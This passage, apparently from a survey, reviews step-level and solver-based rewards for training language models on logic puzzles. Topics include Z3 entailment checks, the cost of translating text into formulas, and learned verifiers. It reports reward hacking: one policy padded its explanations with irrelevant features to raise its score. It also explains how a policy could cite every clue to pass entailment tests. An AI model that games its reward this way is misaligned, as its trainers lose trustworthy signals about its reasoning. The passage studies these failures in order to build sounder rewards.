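The gains are consistent, ranging from 5 to 11 points on a set of law-school admission questions. Most of the benefit on zebra puzzles seems to come from the novelty reward. Without it, three of the four models did worse than with an answer-only reward, and the 4B model wrote an average of 49 steps when it failed, compared with 9 under the full reward.

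Some of SPRING's gain may come from its ability to rank a group of answers even when all of them are wrong, rather than from better logic. Partial credit for satisfied rules can also rank such answers, so a training run with that simpler reward would separate the two explanations. SPRING also checks validity against all the clues, so it can count a correctly guessed house as a novel deduction.

### Two experiments on a 3B model

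The evidence from smaller experiments is weaker. *Rubric as Reward* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO under five reward conditions. Programs can check three of the five criteria in its rubric: the answer, the format and, with Z3, the validity of the steps. The other two, how well the response uses the premises and whether its reasoning is complete, require judgement.

Scoring the machine-checkable criteria separately gave the best accuracy on 166 hard questions from the logic benchmarks FOLIO and ProntoQA. The model got 51.8% right, 6.6 points above the baseline, or about 11 more questions. Merging the same checks into one score worked less well. Training also raised scores on the checkable criteria but lowered them on the others, which the paper calls an "optimization tax". Conditions with nearly the same accuracy differed substantially in the quality of their reasoning.

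*Logic-Verified GRPO* used the same model and benchmarks, and gave credit in proportion to the steps Z3 accepted. Accuracy rose by 8 to 10 points with or without the step reward. The two trained models differed on questions whose correct answer is "unknown". The untrained model got 41.7% of these right, the answer-only model 38.9%, and the model with step rewards 55.6%. Those percentages would fit a set of only 36 questions (15, 14 and 20 correct), so the result needs a larger test.

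### Measuring rewards against exact reasons

Most of these studies have no exact standard for the reasoning as a whole. Yu and colleagues relied on GPT-4o mini, and *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* used another language model to judge soundness because human evaluation would have been impractical at scale. Arunkumar and colleagues avoided this problem by using an access-control task in which a program can compute exactly which features decided each case.

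The exact standard let them test a reward before training anything on it. They wrote explanations of known quality, compared them in pairs, and calculated how often each reward preferred the worse one, counting a tie as half an error. A reward for the decision alone had an error rate of 50.4%, no better than chance, because a good and a bad explanation of the same decision usually tied. A reward for naming enough features to settle the decision had an error rate of 20.8%. The policy later exploited this second reward by padding its explanations with irrelevant features.

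They could also score every answer exactly during training, so they could see the reward rise while the explanations got worse. In one run with a language model as the judge, they did not find this problem. The judge erred on 9.0% of pairs, and the trained model scored 0.865, between the scores of the two runs that used the exact reward. One run with one judge is weak evidence, but it suggests a step checker needn't be perfect if it usually ranks explanations correctly.

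The padding result matters for solver checks because a step entailed by three clues is also entailed by those three plus all the others. A policy can therefore cite the whole puzzle for every step without failing the entailment test. PROOF-R1's rule check makes this harder. PRoSFI, the method in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, allows fewer than five cited facts per step.

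### What the extra checks cost

Translation into formulas causes more errors than the solvers do. Zhang and colleagues used two solvers, Z3 and cvc5, to check 31,588 steps written by three versions of a model. The solvers agreed on all 30,934 steps they could process. The other 654 failed before reaching a solver, mostly because the formula was unreadable. ProverQA supplies its premises as formulas, so the model had to translate only its own steps.

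When the premises need translating too, a failed check may be weak evidence of faulty reasoning. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) checked derivations that people had written for FOLIO problems. It doesn't automatically attribute failures to the human reasoning, because earlier work had found errors in FOLIO's own formulas. Used as a reward, such a check would penalise valid steps.

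Puzzle generators can avoid much of this trouble because they already have the correct formulas for the clues. *SAT-RL* used the true formula in its equivalence reward, and a step checker could use it in place of the policy's translation of the clues. The policy would still have to translate its own steps into formulas, and its prose could contain a bad argument that the formulas leave out. This could happen even under PRoSFI, which gives full reward only when the answer is right and every formal step passes.

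Checking the steps also takes more computation than checking the answer, which needs one pass through the rules. SPRING needs roughly five solver queries per formal step, plus comparisons with the clues, so a response with 11 such steps needs more than 50 queries. Each query on a small puzzle is quick, but calling a prover while the model is writing can leave the GPUs idle. PRoSFI runs its checks after the response is complete, when many can run in parallel.

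The case for step rewards is strongest for questions with two or three possible answers, where a policy can earn much of the reward by guessing, and for applications where people will read the reasoning. A policy is very unlikely to guess a complete Sudoku grid correctly, so a step reward is worth using there only if it helps the policy learn faster or solve more puzzles. SPRING's results suggest that it can, at least for fairly small models.

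### Learned models that score steps

A process reward model is a neural network that scores each reasoning step, given the question and the steps before it. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that developers can combine these scores, for example by averaging them, to rate the whole chain of reasoning. The training labels can come from people or from the model that writes the reasoning. To label a step, that model continues from it many times, and the share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates the step's value.

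Scoring a step by how often the model goes on to reach the right answer can reward lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no puzzle, a worthless step would score about 0.5 if the model guessed afterwards. A strong model might also notice and correct a false step, which would give that step a high score. A solver's entailment test avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on what the model writes next.

In *Verify to Amplify* (2026), Balcan, Blum and colleagues analyse the use of a learned verifier to guide a model one step at a time. Accepting a wrong step is usually worse than rejecting a correct one, because the model builds on the accepted mistake but can try again after a rejection. They prove that a good enough verifier can turn a model that only occasionally finds a correct next step into a reliable one.

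Small error rates add up over a long argument, though. Suppose a model proposes a correct step one time in five, and the verifier accepts every correct step and 1% of wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the verifier accepts something, the accepted step is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.01} \approx 0.96$$

The chance of no mistake over 20 steps is about 46%. That is much better than the model could do without a verifier, but a complete and correctly translated solver check would catch every wrong step.

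The verifier's feedback also changes what the model writes, so a verifier trained on a fixed collection of arguments may have to judge unfamiliar ones. Balcan and colleagues instead train the verifier on the arguments that arise as it interacts with the model, with an expert marking the first faulty step. On a logic puzzle, a solver could replace the expert, but wherever a solver can mark the faulty step, it can also supply the reward directly. A learned verifier is more useful for reasoning that nobody can reliably translate into formulas.
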